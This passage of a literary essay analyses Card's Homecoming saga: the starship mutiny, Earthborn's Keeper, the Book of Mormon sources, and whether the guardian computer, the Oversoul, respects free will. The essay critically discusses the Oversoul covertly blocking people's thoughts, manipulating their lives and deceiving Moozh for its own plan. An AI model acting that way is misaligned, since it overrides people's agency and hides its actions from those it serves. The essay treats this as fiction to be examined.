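Nafai therefore had help. Issib is the most likely helper, because he and Nafai are already working on the life-support program together in the first chapter. If he helped, he must have known that his own daughter was one of the obvious candidates. The more parents on Nafai's side agreed before they went to sleep, the less reason Luet had to fear that they would wake up and find their children stolen. But Nafai couldn't have asked Elemak or his friends without revealing the plan.

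According to the publisher's description at Barnes & Noble, both factions want to wake the children early and gain "years of influence" over their minds. Elemak secretly set the computer to wake him and his children about six years into the voyage, according to Nolan. He could have had about four years with them while Nafai lay unconscious in a capsule.

Both brothers were also deceiving people who had reason to trust them. Nolan says that before the launch Volemak made everyone swear to follow Nafai. Elemak swore but kept waiting for his father to die. Nafai accepted the oath without telling half the people who swore it that he would spend the voyage preparing their nephews and nieces to oppose them.

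The Oversoul should have been able to stop Elemak. The same description calls it "truly in control of this journey", and its copy runs the ship's computers, including the sleepers' life support. Perhaps it overlooked the alarm, as it had once overlooked Vusadka in its own memory. If so, it was a poor guardian to trust with a plan that depended on Elemak staying asleep. Or it may have known about the alarm and let it wake him while the children it had wanted to raise as Nafai's defenders were still young.

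### The mutiny

The alarm wakes everyone, and in Whaley's words "all hell breaks loose". A child who was eight at the launch is now about fourteen. The plan needed another four years to produce the adults Luet described.

Elemak accuses Nafai of robbing him of his children's loyalty, although his children would have slept through the lessons if Nafai and Luet followed the plan as she described it. But their cousins have grown up while his sons are still children, and he can easily see what that will mean when both groups are adults. Luet had predicted that this would anger the parents of the sleeping children.

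Elemak ties Nafai up and tortures him. According to a reader's review on LibraryCat, he beats his brother with a steel pipe and caves in his skull, and Nafai survives only because of the cloak. The cloak can also throw bolts of electricity strong enough to kill, but Elemak has locked up the children. TV Tropes describes a scene in which one of the teenagers asks the Oversoul why none of the adults will stand up to Elemak, and it explains that they don't dare while he is holding their children hostage.

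Nola Tillman, another reviewer on Goodreads, understands why the parents keep quiet but is uneasy about their silence, because few groups have had more reason to think about the long-term effects of giving in. She admires Chveya, the girl Luet sent back to bed in the first chapter, who stands up to Elemak when the parents will not.

Accounts differ on how the mutiny ends. Tillman says that Elemak relents, while TV Tropes says that the two brothers swear loyalty to their father, Volemak, to end the conflict. The reviewer on LibraryCat found the whole thing confusing and thought that it "just seemed to vanish". These accounts can all be true, since Elemak may have seen that he couldn't win and welcomed an oath that let him stop without giving in to his younger brother. Everyone knows that Elemak will keep his word only while Volemak is alive.

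The truce lasts into the first years on Earth, despite two killings. According to the LibraryCat review, Vas learns that his wife Sevet has been sleeping with Elemak. He murders Obring and then goes after Elemak, but talks for so long that Mebbekew arrives and kills Vas. After Volemak dies, Elemak takes Nafai and his people hostage, and the Oversoul puts everyone to sleep. Nafai's followers leave to build a settlement elsewhere, and Elemak begins a war against them.

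### Whose forecast was better

The Oversoul understood Elemak better than Luet did. It said that he was only waiting, that he would strike before the children were old enough to matter, and that the community would divide. All of this happened. Luet had hoped that Nafai could keep the community united, but he couldn't, even with the cloak and an oath from the whole family.

She was also wrong, or at least exaggerating, when she said the plan would cause the split. Elemak must have set his alarm before he went to sleep, so the plan can't have provoked him unless somebody had told him about it. Her fear that all her friends would hate her doesn't seem to have come true either. The colony splits into Nafai's people and Elemak's, and the parents who had supposedly lost their children don't form a third party against both.

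However, Luet was right that the plan would make enemies angrier, and that the cloak would keep Nafai alive. A dozen half-grown children could not protect him, and Elemak used children to keep the adults from resisting. He might have done the same with sleeping children by threatening to damage their capsules, so the plan may not have made the families any more vulnerable. But it did give him a justified complaint, that Nafai had secretly spent years turning the next generation against him. Before the voyage he could only say that the Oversoul had preferred his younger brother.

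The Oversoul's calculation was also less reliable than it looked. The Oversoul treated Elemak, Mebbekew, Obring and Vas as one small fighting force, but Vas killed one of the others and died trying to kill another. It left out the women, although Elemak's wife, Eiadh, eventually took Nafai's side. It also left out Chveya, who at about fourteen did more to oppose Elemak than most of the adults did.

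Refusing the plan might have been disastrous in one respect. If Nafai had gone to sleep when everyone else did, Elemak's alarm could have woken Elemak while Nafai lay helpless, and the cloak might not have been enough to protect him. The Oversoul's plan may have saved Nafai's life by keeping him awake. But only Nafai, and perhaps Luet, had to stay awake for that, and neither had to take anyone's child. Better still, the Oversoul could have cancelled the alarm or woken Nafai as soon as Elemak stirred.

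The Oversoul could also have left the unwilling men on Harmony. The colony would have lost several families and badly needed strength, but the four men in its calculation would have been on another planet. Instead, the Oversoul took them all and asked Luet to prepare the children for the fight that followed.

Luet was right to refuse, though she underestimated Elemak. The Oversoul had shown that Nafai was in danger, but not that raising a dozen children in secret would make him safer. When Elemak took hostages a second time, on Earth, Nafai's people escaped without the help of trained children because the Oversoul put everyone to sleep.

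## Shedemei, Akma and the search for the Keeper of Earth

*Earthborn* takes place about five hundred years after the landing, when Shedemei is the only traveller from Harmony still alive. According to Blackstone Unlimited's summary of the audiobook, Nafai gave her the cloak of the starmaster when he chose to live out his life on Earth. TV Tropes adds that he did so to prevent an all-out war with Elemak and the diggers, a ratlike underground species. Shedemei returned to the starship with her husband, Zdorab, whom she has long outlived. The cloak lengthens her life, and she spends most of her time in suspended animation. Now and then the Oversoul wakes her, and she tends the planet below like a garden.

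Shedemei's companion is the copy of the Oversoul that left Harmony with the ship. According to the prologue, which a reader has posted in Romanian on Goodreads, it watches over far fewer people than it did on Harmony and has much less power to intervene. It has put satellites around Earth and remembers everything they record. The people on Earth have forgotten much, including most of the science the travellers brought. Diggers tunnel through soil and tree trunks, while the batlike angels build roofed nests in the branches and hang upside down to sleep, talk and teach. Humans live on the ground between them and usually rule, because they still know more than the other two.

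Despite its satellites, the Oversoul has not found the Keeper. The Kirkus review of *Earthborn* notes that the Keeper's influence is obvious though nobody can locate it. The Oversoul has to learn about the Keeper mainly from the dreams of people in the villages it watches.

### Shedemei goes down to Earth

Eventually Shedemei has such dreams herself. According to the jacket copy in Sacramento Public Library's *Earthborn*, the Keeper sends her powerful warnings that she is needed on the surface. She decides to go and to search for the Keeper by serving it until they meet. She had joined the journey from Basilica unwillingly, but this time she could choose to stay on her starship.

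In Darakemba, an empire founded by Nafai's people, a movement wants to go back to oppressing the diggers. Shedemei starts a school there, evidently named in honour of her own teacher, Rasa. Barnes & Noble's chapter list for *Earthborn* includes "Rasaro's School", and "ro" is a title for a teacher.

Shedemei hides her identity but uses her real name. People know a legend about a woman called Shedemei, the One Who Was Never Buried, and assume the new teacher was named after her. She even keeps the old pronunciation, which other people have changed to suit the angels' voices. TV Tropes says that one elderly digger woman guesses the truth. Shedemei answers her evasively, fearing that the woman will forget it is a secret and blurt it out.

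Shedemei's secrecy does less harm than the Oversoul's did on Harmony. Parents in Darakemba don't know that their children's teacher has a starship, but they can find out what she teaches, argue with her about it and take their children home. They could do none of this if she made them forget their own ideas, as the Oversoul did to people on Harmony. Her secrecy is harder to defend when she uses the cloak to confront people who don't know what it is.

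### Akma's reasons for disbelief

Akma leads the movement. His father, Akmaro, is a priest devoted to the Keeper. Card begins the novel with Akma's childhood, in the chapter that Barnes & Noble reproduces. Akmaro had taught that humans, diggers and angels should live as equals, and had taught ordinary people to read, which priests had sworn not to do. When the king's men came for him with swords, he escaped into the wilderness with his family and followers, but diggers captured and enslaved them there.

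At seven, Akma works in the maize fields without enough food or water. He has seen an old man drop dead there and a taskmaster beat the man's widow for stopping to weep over him. When the diggers came, Akmaro forbade his people to fight because the Keeper did not want its children killed. Akma concludes that the Keeper is "a poor excuse for a god" if it can't save its worshippers from slavery. The one time he says something like this aloud, his father refuses to speak to him for the rest of the night. Akma may talk to his parents only in whispers after dark, so this silence is the worst thing in the world to him, and he learns to hide what he thinks.

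The first person to protect Akma is Didul, an enemy whose father rules the diggers of that land and hates Akmaro. Didul orders the taskmaster not to hit Akma or his sister without permission. He then offers Akma fruit and cakes but refuses to let him take any to his family. Akma realises that Didul wants to turn him against his father, but Didul has stopped a beating, which is more than Akma has ever seen the Keeper do.

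Akma's experience is good evidence against a Keeper who protects its worshippers, but much weaker evidence against one who lets them suffer. At seven he despises the Keeper but doesn't question that it exists. By adulthood he denies its existence and leads others to deny it too.

Akma is wrong about the Keeper, but he could have reached his conclusion honestly, because the evidence against it is largely testimony. Some of his people have dreams that they attribute to the Keeper, and they also have golden plates on which their ancestors wrote their history. Akma could dismiss the dreams as wishes, as Elemak did with his own dream about a wife, and the plates as legend. The best evidence for the old stories is the starship and Shedemei herself, but she is keeping the ship and her origins secret. Even she and the Oversoul, who have much more evidence than Akma, don't know what the Keeper is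 or where it is.

His followers, who include the king's four sons, may have worse reasons for believing his argument than he has. According to TV Tropes, a man with Hushidh's gift senses the ties between people rather than seeing them as she did, and instinctively draws them to himself, sometimes without knowing he has the gift. Akma fits this description well. If he has the gift, the princes may have accepted his argument because they were already attached to him.

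### The charge that Card makes disbelief dishonest

Smith finds that Card's treatment of atheists gets harsher as the saga goes on. In *The Call of Earth*, a character argues that neither side has better evidence, so people should choose the belief that makes life worth living. In the later novels *Earthfall* and *Earthborn*, Smith finds, atheists are as biased as believers, and worse off because they don't know it. By the end of *Earthborn*, he says, the story implies that atheists know in their hearts that there is a God but are too proud to admit it, and that pantheists and religious liberals are atheists trying to deceive people.

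Amos Lamb, a reviewer on Goodreads, objects that Card also draws a parallel between atheism and racial prejudice. Card does this through Akma, who rejects the Keeper and wants to oppress the diggers. A reader disgusted by Akma's prejudice will find it hard to give his atheism a fair hearing, much as Elemak's family found it hard to listen fairly to his objections to the journey. But the two opinions don't depend on each other. The kingdom where Akma was born had both a powerful priesthood and digger slaves, and a man could deny the Keeper and still treat diggers as his equals.

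The first chapter offers some defence against Smith's charge, because Card gives Akma a reason for his contempt that has nothing to do with pride. As a hungry child, Akma sees his father's god do nothing. If the adult Akma secretly knows better, as Smith reads the ending, then Card has replaced a serious objection with a character flaw, and nobody has to answer it.

Akma's movement also does some good, though not the good he wants. In her Goodreads review, Nola Tillman traces how church and state separate in the novel. Thirteen years before Akma and the princes attack the church, the king announces that priests will no longer be his servants. The final break comes when he has to decide whether to execute someone for rejecting his doctrine. Another reviewer complains that Card makes the supporters of separation the villains. Tillman answers that sort of complaint by saying that these characters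 wanted separation to tear down the Keeper's work, but it turned out to be part of the Keeper's plan. If she is right, the Keeper uses an opponent much as the Oversoul used Moozh.

### Akma's coma

Shedemei, wearing the starmaster's cloak, finally confronts Akma and his friends. One Goodreads reviewer describes the scene as a vision from God that is "actually just Shedemei", although God did send her. Akma falls into a coma. According to TV Tropes, the Keeper causes it and forces him to feel all the pain his actions have caused, one victim at a time. The Oversoul tells Shedemei that Akma is alive and whole but, as far as it can tell from his brainwaves, he is screaming.

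The Oversoul seems to be only an observer here, which supports the view that the Keeper is responsible. Akma's friends can't know that, and a careful sceptic among them might suspect that the strange woman had used a machine on Akma. The cloak's electric bolts could have knocked him out. Instead, his friends give up their campaign and start to preach equality. They are right about the diggers, but what they saw is weak evidence for the Keeper.

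Critics disagree about how free Akma is. Publishers Weekly's *Earthborn* (1995) says that he sees the evil he has caused and "selects his future", and calls this conclusion "a joy to read". Smith claims that neither the Oversoul nor the Keeper ever interferes with human freedom, but this is hard to reconcile with Akma's coma. He doesn't agree to it and can't end it, and if a human ruler did the same to a dissenter, people would call it torture.

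The Keeper's treatment of Akma can be defended in part. It lets him follow his forbidden idea to its conclusion and preach it in public, while the Oversoul would never have allowed a man planning war wagons to do the same. When the Keeper intervenes, it gives Akma knowledge instead of taking it away, so that he knows what the diggers' suffering, which he had treated as unimportant, is like. This resembles a judge making an offender listen to his victims, which is not mind control.

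Unlike the judge, the Keeper makes Akma scream. Pain can change what someone says and does whether or not he has learned anything. After this ordeal Akma could hardly go on believing that there was no Keeper, so that part of his change is not free. His decision about what to do with the rest of his life may be free, if he could have woken up believing in the Keeper and still hating it, as he did when he was seven. Publishers Weekly's word "selects" suggests that he has a real choice at the end, though he makes it just after the Keeper has shown what it can do to him.

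Akma had also been a victim before he was punished. The Keeper could have shown the taskmaster what Akma felt in the maize field, which might have prevented much of what Akma did later.

### What the Keeper does, and what it is

Besides sending dreams and putting Akma in a coma, the Keeper drove most of humanity off Earth with a sudden ice age, according to TV Tropes, which must have added to the damage from the wars. It also sent a digger girl an image of Nafai's face a thousand years before his birth. The Oversoul can make forecasts, but it has never done anything like that.

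So the Keeper does compel people on at least these two occasions, and far more violently than the Oversoul usually does. But unlike the Oversoul, which interfered constantly, it leaves people alone for centuries while they enslave and kill each other. Frank R., another Goodreads reviewer, thinks Card excuses this too easily with the Keeper's long-term plan, in which a few million murdered people hardly matter. Luet had made much the same complaint about the Oversoul.

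Descriptions of the Keeper's nature vary. The jacket copy calls it a "central intelligence", which makes it sound like another computer. Kirkus Reviews calls it "a sort of Gaean planetary consciousness", meaning that Earth itself is aware, and WorldCat's entry for *Earthborn* calls it "the supreme being". According to TV Tropes, Card never says outright that the Keeper is God, but it is so powerful that it might as well be. Readers on Goodreads mostly take it to be God, and several were disappointed. Zach, one of the angriest, says the explanation comes about fifty pages from the end and that Card never explains how the Keeper's dreams travel faster than light.

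The Keeper isn't a machine, although the founders built the Oversoul, a computer, in imitation of it. The plan to connect the Oversoul to Earth's master computer for reprogramming could therefore never have worked as the first novel's jacket copy describes it.

A reviewer named Phil asks why the Keeper needed an Oversoul if it could send dreams to Harmony directly. Part of the answer is that humans built the Oversoul, and the Keeper may never have wanted it, but that doesn't explain why the Keeper waited forty million years to offer advice.

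### The answer for Harmony

The Oversoul had come to learn how to keep control of Harmony. According to TV Tropes, the Keeper eventually tells it, in effect, to stop trying and let the people there do what they will. The Oversoul has already done everything it could for them, and they will either find their own way back to Earth or destroy themselves.

Tillman describes Shedemei's last dream from the Keeper, an instruction to send a probe back to Harmony, presumably with the Keeper's answer to the original Oversoul. Tillman asks why Nafai or Luet couldn't have had the same dream five centuries earlier, since nothing in *Earthborn* seems to make it possible only now.

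The message could reach Harmony too late, because the Oversoul had predicted a catastrophic war within a thousand years. Earth is a thousand light-years away, so if the ship flew slower than light, at least a thousand years passed on Harmony during the voyage. After five hundred years on Earth and at least another thousand for the probe, the message would arrive more than 2,500 years after the travellers left. If the voyage took only the hundred years that Luet dreaded, and the probe is as fast as the ship, the message would arrive after about seven hundred years, perhaps before the war.

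Card spends very little space on this. On Goodreads, Phil says that the resolution for Harmony takes up about a paragraph, and Jenny H. finished the novel believing that Card never explains how the Oversoul's problem was solved. She is right that nobody repairs the original Oversoul. Card doesn't say whether it is still working when the probe arrives, whether it obeys, whether the war comes, or whether anyone on Harmony ever learns that a computer had been choosing which thoughts they could finish.

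## Card's religious source and the dispute over free will

The Keeper's message, that the Oversoul should let the people of Harmony do what they will, fits Card's religion. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) teaches that God gave people the freedom to choose between good and evil and will not take it back. But when Card retold his church's scripture as science fiction, he gave God's role to a computer that had been taking choices away from people for forty million years.

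### The Book of Mormon as a space voyage

Joseph Smith, the founder of the church, published the Book of Mormon in 1830 and said that he had translated it from golden plates with God's help. It begins with a family who leave Jerusalem around 600 BC, cross a desert and sail to the Americas, where the descendants of two of the brothers, Nephi and Laman, fight each other for centuries. Card took much of his plot and many of his characters from it:

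| Book of Mormon | Homecoming |
|---|---|
| God | The Oversoul, and later the Keeper of Earth |
| Lehi and Sariah, who leave Jerusalem | Volemak and Rasa, who leave Basilica |
| Laman and Lemuel, the rebellious elder sons | Elemak and Mebbekew |
| Sam and Nephi, the loyal younger sons | Issib and Nafai |
| Laban and his servant Zoram | Gaballufix and his librarian Zdorab |
| The brass plates, and a brass ball that guides the family | The Index |
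| The ship that Nephi builds on God's instructions | The starship |
| Alma, a priest's son who attacks the church with the king's four sons | Akma |

The parallels continue after the killing of Gaballufix. During the ocean crossing, Laman and Lemuel tie Nephi up, and God sends a storm that nearly sinks the ship before they let him go. When Elemak ties Nafai up on the starship, the Oversoul cannot send a storm, and Nafai must rely on the cloak to heal him. Akma's coma also comes from scripture. An angel confronts Alma, who collapses and later describes three days of torment over his sins, which ended when he called on Jesus for mercy. Although the Keeper's treatment of Akma looks like torture, Latter-day Saints read the original as a story about God's mercy.

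Christopher C. Smith finds that Card follows Mormon scholarship as well as scripture. The travellers land in Central America, where some defenders of the Book of Mormon think its events took place, and Card turns the compass points by ninety degrees, as their theory requires. The travellers assume that the land is empty and then discover that others live there. Many defenders now say that Lehi's family also arrived in an inhabited land, although the text seems to describe an empty one. The Oversoul sends raw information that the receiver's brain has to put into words, which resembles Card's view of how Joseph Smith translated the plates. Card blames the translator, rather than God, for the book's anachronisms and bad grammar.

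Collings, whose *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism* appeared in volume 25 of *Dialogue*, thinks Card wants readers to notice both the source and his departures from it. Elemak and Mebbekew share the attitudes of Laman and Lemuel but don't always do the same things, and Issib is a much fuller character than Sam. Collings thinks the novel is more about human motives than theology, since theological truth "is never in doubt in Card's fictions". He may mean that Card's own faith is never in doubt. Within the story, theology is very much in doubt, because Nafai learns that the god he has prayed to all his life is a machine.

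### Why Card borrowed from scripture

Some readers worried that Card had plagiarised the Book of Mormon. He answered them in a 1993 open letter about the first novel, putting "plagiarism" in quotation marks in the title. In *Orson Scott Card* (1994), Eugene England, a Mormon literary critic and friend of Card's, reviewed the letter together with the novels and *A Storyteller in Zion*, a collection of Card's essays and speeches. The review's subtitle, "The Book of Mormon as History and Science Fiction", describes the two ways Card was using the book at the time.

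Card makes the historical argument in "The Book of Mormon: Artifact or Artifice?", a 1993 talk at Brigham Young University. It became the first chapter of the collection, according to Insights' *Popular Novelist Asks, "Is the Book of Mormon Fake?"* (1996). Card asks, as a novelist, whether the Book of Mormon is an ancient record or something Joseph Smith made up. Lindsay (2018), in *Orson Scott Card's "Artifact or Artifice"*, explains that Card looks for the assumptions that authors bring into a text without noticing. What an author explains, and what he leaves out because everyone knows it, can show when and where he lived. Card concludes that the book does not read like the work of an American of the 1820s. Lindsay thinks most of Card's analysis has held up.

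One scene shows how closely the essay and the novels are connected. In 1 Nephi 7, an unnamed woman saves Nephi's life by pleading with Laman. Readers often take her for Nephi's future wife, but Card thinks Laman would have been more likely to listen to his own. According to Smith, Card uses this interpretation in *The Ships of Earth*. He used the novel to work out why people in the scripture might have behaved as they did.

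The charge of plagiarism is weak. A plagiarist tries to hide the source, but Card named his hero Nafai, which readers of the Book of Mormon would recognise as a version of Nephi. Most of his readers were not Mormons, though, and those who had never read the book would have credited him with inventing the whole plot. England (1997), in *Pastwatch*, calls the saga "more fully veiled" than Card's Alvin Maker books, a fantasy series that retells Joseph Smith's life. But writers have always retold old stories, and the dialogue, the technology and most of the motives in Homecoming are Card's own.

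Card gives a similar defence against a different accusation, that his novels are Mormon propaganda. In Mormon Artist's interview *Orson Scott Card*, he says that any atheist could borrow a plot from scripture, and asks whether a writer who borrows from the *Odyssey* is promoting Athena or Zeus. The comparison is weak because Card believes in the religion whose scripture he borrows from, while modern writers who borrow from the *Odyssey* usually don't worship its gods. Smith, who is not a member of the church, said in a talk reported by Deseret News that Card could "hardly have been unaware" that the series made the Book of Mormon stories more plausible. He has a point about the characters' motives, but some of Card's other improvements, such as adding a hologram, can't make the scripture more plausible because Nephi has no hologram in it.

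In a 1985 letter that England quotes, Card expects his stories to reveal his beliefs, "both orthodox and unwittingly heretical", and thinks that the messages a writer includes unconsciously are the most powerful. He said much the same in Locus' *Orson Scott Card* (2002). His stated intentions therefore can't settle whether the Oversoul respects free will, since he may have meant to write a guardian that his church could approve of but written something else.

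### What the church teaches about choice

Latter-day Saints call the freedom to choose "agency". The Book of Mormon's fullest account of agency is in 2 Nephi 2, where Lehi, the model for Volemak, speaks to one of his younger sons shortly before dying. Busby argues in *The Most Mormon Magic System* that another Mormon novelist, Brandon Sanderson, turned agency into a system of magic.

Lehi starts by claiming that there must be "an opposition in all things". Without it, there would be no righteousness or wickedness, happiness or misery. People can choose between good and evil only if they know the difference and are drawn to both. God has given them this knowledge and made them free "to act for themselves and not to be acted upon".

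Moses 4:3, in another book of Latter-day Saint scripture, describes an attempt to take this freedom away. Before human life on Earth begins, Satan offers to save every human soul and asks for God's honour in return. God casts him out for rebelling and because he "sought to destroy the agency of man". The verse doesn't say how Satan would have done it. He might have forced everyone to be good or spared people the consequences of being bad.

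The founders' plan for Harmony resembles Satan's offer because it secured a good result for everybody by removing the choices that could spoil it. But the founders asked for no honour in return, although their computer has come to receive a great deal. They also promised much less than Satan, who offered to save every soul. The founders only wanted humanity to survive, and people on Harmony are still free to do evil on a small scale.

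Blocking is harder to reconcile with Lehi. When a woman begins to imagine a wheel and finds herself thinking about supper, the Oversoul has acted upon her in exactly Lehi's sense, because she did not decide against wheels herself.

A believer could answer that God limits people as well. Nobody can kill an enemy by wishing him dead, and Lehi does not conclude from this that people lack agency. On this view, the Oversoul has only added a few limits to the natural ones. However, natural limits leave people free to think. Someone who can't fly can still watch birds, wonder how they do it, and one day build a glider. On Harmony, the Oversoul would stop her when she began to wonder. She wouldn't know that she had met a limit, so she couldn't look for a way around it or argue for removing it.

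### Whether the Oversoul leaves people free

Smith claims that the Oversoul never interferes with "human freedom or moral responsibility", as part of a larger claim that Card's novels always insist on people choosing their destiny without "external manipulation of any kind". But Hushidh, though often glad of the Oversoul's attention, believed it had "bent and manipulated all their lives". SF Encyclopedia also describes the typical messiah in Card's stories as "lonely and manipulative", which suggests that Card finds manipulation more interesting, and perhaps more forgivable, than Smith allows.

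Dreams like Shedemei's fit Lehi's doctrine because they give people a reason to act but leave them able to refuse. Lehi thinks people must feel drawn to act in this way before they can choose at all. Smith would be nearly right if the Oversoul had only sent dreams.

The Oversoul tricked Moozh by discouraging him from doing what it wanted him to do, and the same chapter of scripture contains a parallel. Lehi teaches that Adam and Eve had to eat the forbidden fruit, because otherwise they would have had no children and known no joy. God had forbidden something that his own plan required. But in the Latter-day Saint account, in Moses 3:17, God also tells Adam that he may choose for himself, and warns him that he will die if he eats the fruit. Nobody tells Moozh anything similar. He thinks he is defeating God, so he never gets to decide whether he wants to help.

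The best defence of the blocking is still that it limits the scale of the harm people can do while leaving them to choose between good and evil. Card told White, in *A Conversation With Orson Scott Card*, that "we are what we do to others", and by that standard people under the Oversoul still have many ways to show what they are.

However, the same limits reduce the good that people can do. Suppose the harvest fails in one city while another, five hundred miles away, has grain to spare. Without wagons, the second city can send only what its camels can carry, and without long-distance communication it may not hear about the famine until people have starved. Its citizens might have been willing to save thousands of strangers. The Oversoul leaves them just as generous, but it greatly limits how much they can help, and they will never know that they could have done more.

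The Oversoul also takes away the choice to hold back. A ruler who refuses to use a terrible weapon has done something good, and perhaps very difficult, but one who can't imagine the weapon has done nothing good by not using it. Lehi says that righteousness can't exist without the possibility of wickedness. If he is right, Harmony's long survival is almost no evidence of whether its people are peaceful.

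In the Mormon Artist interview, Card recalls starting a story about an experience he had as a missionary, then dropping it when he realised it might put people off the church. He also says that an official sent his local leaders highlighted pages from his books to cast doubt on his loyalty. Card calls this coercion and compares it to "unrighteous dominion", a Mormon term for the abuse of authority. He chose to give up the missionary story, knowing what it was and why he was dropping it. Under the Oversoul, he would have lost the idea without choosing to and could not have described it later.

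Even if the defence about limiting harm worked for wagons, it would not cover Hushidh's complaint. The Oversoul arranged for her mother to sleep with a general so that they would have gifted children, and later let Basilica fall so that its people would scatter. In both cases, the Oversoul used people's lives to carry out a plan rather than limiting how much harm anyone could do.

Smith links freedom and moral responsibility, but the Oversoul reduces people's freedom without removing their responsibility. A person can be fully to blame for a choice even if someone else has limited his options. Gaballufix is still to blame for plotting murder, whatever the Oversoul did to his other thoughts, though he and everyone else on the planet were less free than they believed.

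### The guardians in *The Worthing Saga*

The godlike guardians in Card's *The Worthing Saga* (1990) protect people from pain and harm and erase their memories of death. Smith gives two reasons why they stop. In one passage of his essay, they decide that such close supervision takes all the meaning out of life and that pain makes joy richer, which he connects with Lehi's "opposition in all things". In another, they stop because they are compromising free will.

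These are separate objections. The first, that guardians do wrong when they remove suffering, hardly applies to the Oversoul, which never tried to make people comfortable. People on Harmony still suffer. The Gorayni cut parents' tongues for teaching a child the wrong language, and Kokor ruins her sister's voice with one punch.

The objection about free will is more serious for the Oversoul. The Worthing guardians erase memories of death and the Oversoul erases ideas, so both take away something people might have learned from. But the Worthing guardians mostly protect people from the consequences of their choices, as Satan may have meant to do in Moses 4, while the Oversoul lets people suffer the consequences but hides some of the choices.

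The Oversoul's withdrawal would also be much more dangerous than that of the Worthing guardians. When the guardians withdraw, people go back to suffering and dying as human beings always have. If the Oversoul withdraws, the people of Harmony could destroy themselves, and they have had no practice in living with weapons that could do it. The founders hoped their descendants would outgrow the instincts that ruined Earth, but the Oversoul's blocks gave them no chance to show whether they had.

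Card's novel *Hot Sleep*, an earlier version of the Worthing story, contains a more generous idea of what a guardian might want. Oxford University Press' *Mormon Science Fiction*, an excerpt from Terryl Givens's history of Mormon culture, discusses the novel, whose hero, Jason Worthing, founds a new world and finds that "the best part of being God" is creating someone who surpasses you. The Oversoul, by contrast, kept the people of Harmony from even catching up with their founders, who had starships.

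The Worthing guardians change their minds on their own, whereas the Oversoul needs the Keeper to tell it. Even then, the Keeper's reason is that the Oversoul has done everything it could, not that it should never have blocked people's thoughts. Card therefore never condemns the blocking in the Homecoming saga as plainly as he condemns the guardians' protection in *The Worthing Saga*.

### A god that can be wrong

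It is easier for a Mormon writer than for most Christian writers to replace God with a machine that works through satellites and altered genes. Card told Beliefnet's *fantastic journeys* (2000) that Mormons are "theologically not so far removed from science fiction". In their teaching, as Smith summarises it, God was once a man who became divine by gaining knowledge with the help of other advanced beings, and miracles obey the laws of nature. Givens quotes Card as saying that Mormons have explained godhood "in a completely rationalistic way".

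But Latter-day Saints believe that God is the father of the people he guides, whereas people built the Oversoul. It follows its founders' rules, so if they misjudged which ideas were dangerous, it would go on enforcing their mistake for as long as it lasted. Nephi can trust that God has a good reason for an order he doesn't understand, but Nafai has to wonder whether some engineers forty million years ago foresaw anything like his situation. They probably didn't, since they expected the machine to last only half that long.

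Card still includes a god who knows better than the Oversoul. The Oversoul looks to the Keeper for guidance, and by the last novel the Keeper has taken over God's role in the story. Card can therefore write a god who makes mistakes without suggesting that God does. The Keeper also eventually tells the Oversoul to abandon its policy, which weakens Smith's claim, since Smith treats the two as though they followed the same one.

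A Latter-day Saint can see God's decision to leave a sinner alone as respect for agency, because God could have stepped in. The Oversoul can break down, so when it leaves a politician alone with his plans for war wagons, it may simply lack the power to stop him. People on Harmony become freer as the machine decays. Someone who cared only about Lehi's doctrine might even welcome the breakdown, but every character who understands it treats it as an emergency.

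Card had also written about obeying the wrong voice in *Seventh Son*, the first Alvin Maker novel. In it, a minister named Reverend Thrower is visited by what he takes for an angel. He tries to shake the visitor's hand and feels nothing. Smith points out that this follows a test in Mormon scripture for telling angels from devils. Thrower ignores the result, and when the visitor asks him to kill Alvin, he readily agrees. Nafai cannot shake the Oversoul's hand, and a test for devils would not help him much anyway, because the Oversoul means well. It is usually right about facts but may be wrong about what to do, and that kind of error is much harder to detect than a devil.

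Because the Oversoul is weak, people have a part in its work that they would not have under an all-powerful god. England admires an idea in the Alvin Maker books that God and his children need each other to become fully themselves. The Oversoul needs people for more practical reasons, since it can't explore its own memory without Zdorab or repair a starship without Nafai. But the people it relies on are in a good position to tell it when it is wrong.

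Nephi's objection to killing Laban can't improve God's plan, because a perfect God has already thought of everything, but Luet's objections to raising the children in secret could have improved the Oversoul's plan. Discussing some of Card's other novels, England worries that reducing people to enemies with a fixed nature leads to violence. That worry applies here too, because the Oversoul had counted Elemak's small sons as part of a future army.

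Card had little scripture to draw on for this dispute. According to Smith, Card was bothered that the Book of Mormon names only three women, and Nephi's wife isn't one of them. He had to invent nearly everything about Luet and Hushidh, who question the Oversoul more sharply than any of the men who believe in it.
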